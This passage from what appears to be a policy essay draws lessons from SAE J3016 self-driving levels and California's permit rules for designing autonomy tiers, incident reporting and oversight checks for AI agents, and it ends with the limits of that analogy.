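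The Tesla dispute supports her view. Smith and Tesla could agree that the software was functionally Level 2, so they disagreed only about how the law should treat a more ambitious goal. California also changed its definitions of "remote driver" and "remote assistant" to match J3016 after companies complained that its draft did not follow industry standards.

The levels were most useful for assigning responsibility. Each level specifies whether a person must watch the road, be ready to take over, or just ride as a passenger. A court may still have to decide who is liable for a crash, but it can start from a clear account of what each party was supposed to do. Morris and colleagues are therefore right that levels are useful for discussion. The trouble in California came from using them to decide who needed a permit, because that decision requires evidence J3016 was not designed to provide.

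### Lessons for AI tiers

A developer's stated intention should not determine its system's tier. Tesla could stay outside California's testing rules by calling its software Level 2, and an AI company could similarly call an agent a supervised assistant. AI developers already classify many of their own models, and the risk is greatest in schemes based on the user's role, such as Feng and colleagues' levels for AI agents. A regulator should be able to use test results, internal plans and advertising as evidence. Intention still matters for unfinished systems, because a company may be developing an agent to work alone even if staff approve every action during testing.

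An autonomy tier should include the conditions it applies to. An agent that works alone on a sealed test computer resembles the enclosed shuttle, and it may need much less strict duties than a closely supervised agent with access to a bank's payment system. California's list of permit changes is a useful model for the reviews that Sharkey and colleagues want whenever an AI system gains new affordances.

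Some duties should apply both above and below an important threshold. Federal crash-reporting rules covered Tesla's software while people were still arguing about its SAE level. For AI, incident reporting could begin at a low tier, and expensive duties such as strong protection against theft could begin at a higher one. Developers would then gain less from staying just below the higher threshold, and the reports would help regulators judge whether it was set correctly.

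If a low tier assumes human supervision, someone has to check that the supervision works. Tesla originally checked drivers' attention by sensing their hands on the steering wheel, and some people fooled the sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel. J3016 would still class such a person as the driver. That is reasonable for describing roles, but it is a poor basis for lighter duties, as is a user's approval of an AI agent's actions without reading them.

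A regulator of AI agents would learn more from records of why people intervened, and what would have happened otherwise, than from a count of interventions alone. California used to require companies to report every time their test vehicles left autonomous mode. It dropped the requirement because the reports included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little useful information about safety. It now asks about failures that prevent a system from driving reliably. For AI agents, a fall in interventions could mean that the agent has improved or that its users have stopped checking.

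Regulators should also write their own definitions for terms that carry legal duties, or at least check each new edition of a standard before adopting it. Smith pointed out that California's earlier rules cited an edition of J3016 that lacked the sentence about supervised prototypes, although later editions had it. The new rules cite the 2021 edition, which includes it. Automatically adopting every new edition would avoid such delays, but it would let a private committee change companies' legal duties. Regulators face the same choice when AI rules refer to an outside benchmark or a company's own framework.

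### Where the analogy fails

Driving is one task with a fairly clear standard of success. The designers of a motorway driving feature can list the roads, speeds and weather it is built for, and at Levels 3 and 4 the feature is supposed to work only in those conditions. The developer of a general-purpose model can't draw up such a list because the model has no fixed task. Users may ask it to write a contract or explain a chemistry experiment.

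Drivers and manufacturers usually want the car to arrive safely. SAE J3016 can therefore treat a supervising driver as a source of safety, at least if the driver pays attention. That assumption fails when a criminal supervises an AI agent.

The strongest evidence in driving comes from crashes and miles, and AI has no close equivalent. Even for cars, test mileage reveals less than it might seem to. If a light vehicle completes California's 50,000 miles without a crash, we can be 95% confident only that its crash rate is below about one per 17,000 miles. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To be equally confident that an automated fleet was no deadlier, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death:

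3 / (1.2 / 100,000,000) = 250,000,000 miles

A fleet of 2,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover that distance in two and a half years. For a general-purpose model, it is unclear what to count in place of miles. A million conversations about cooking provide almost no evidence of what the model would do for someone planning a biological attack. Regulators could collect incident rates for narrower uses, such as agents that make payments, where each transaction is a natural unit. For rare catastrophes, they will have to rely much more on tests of particular dangers.
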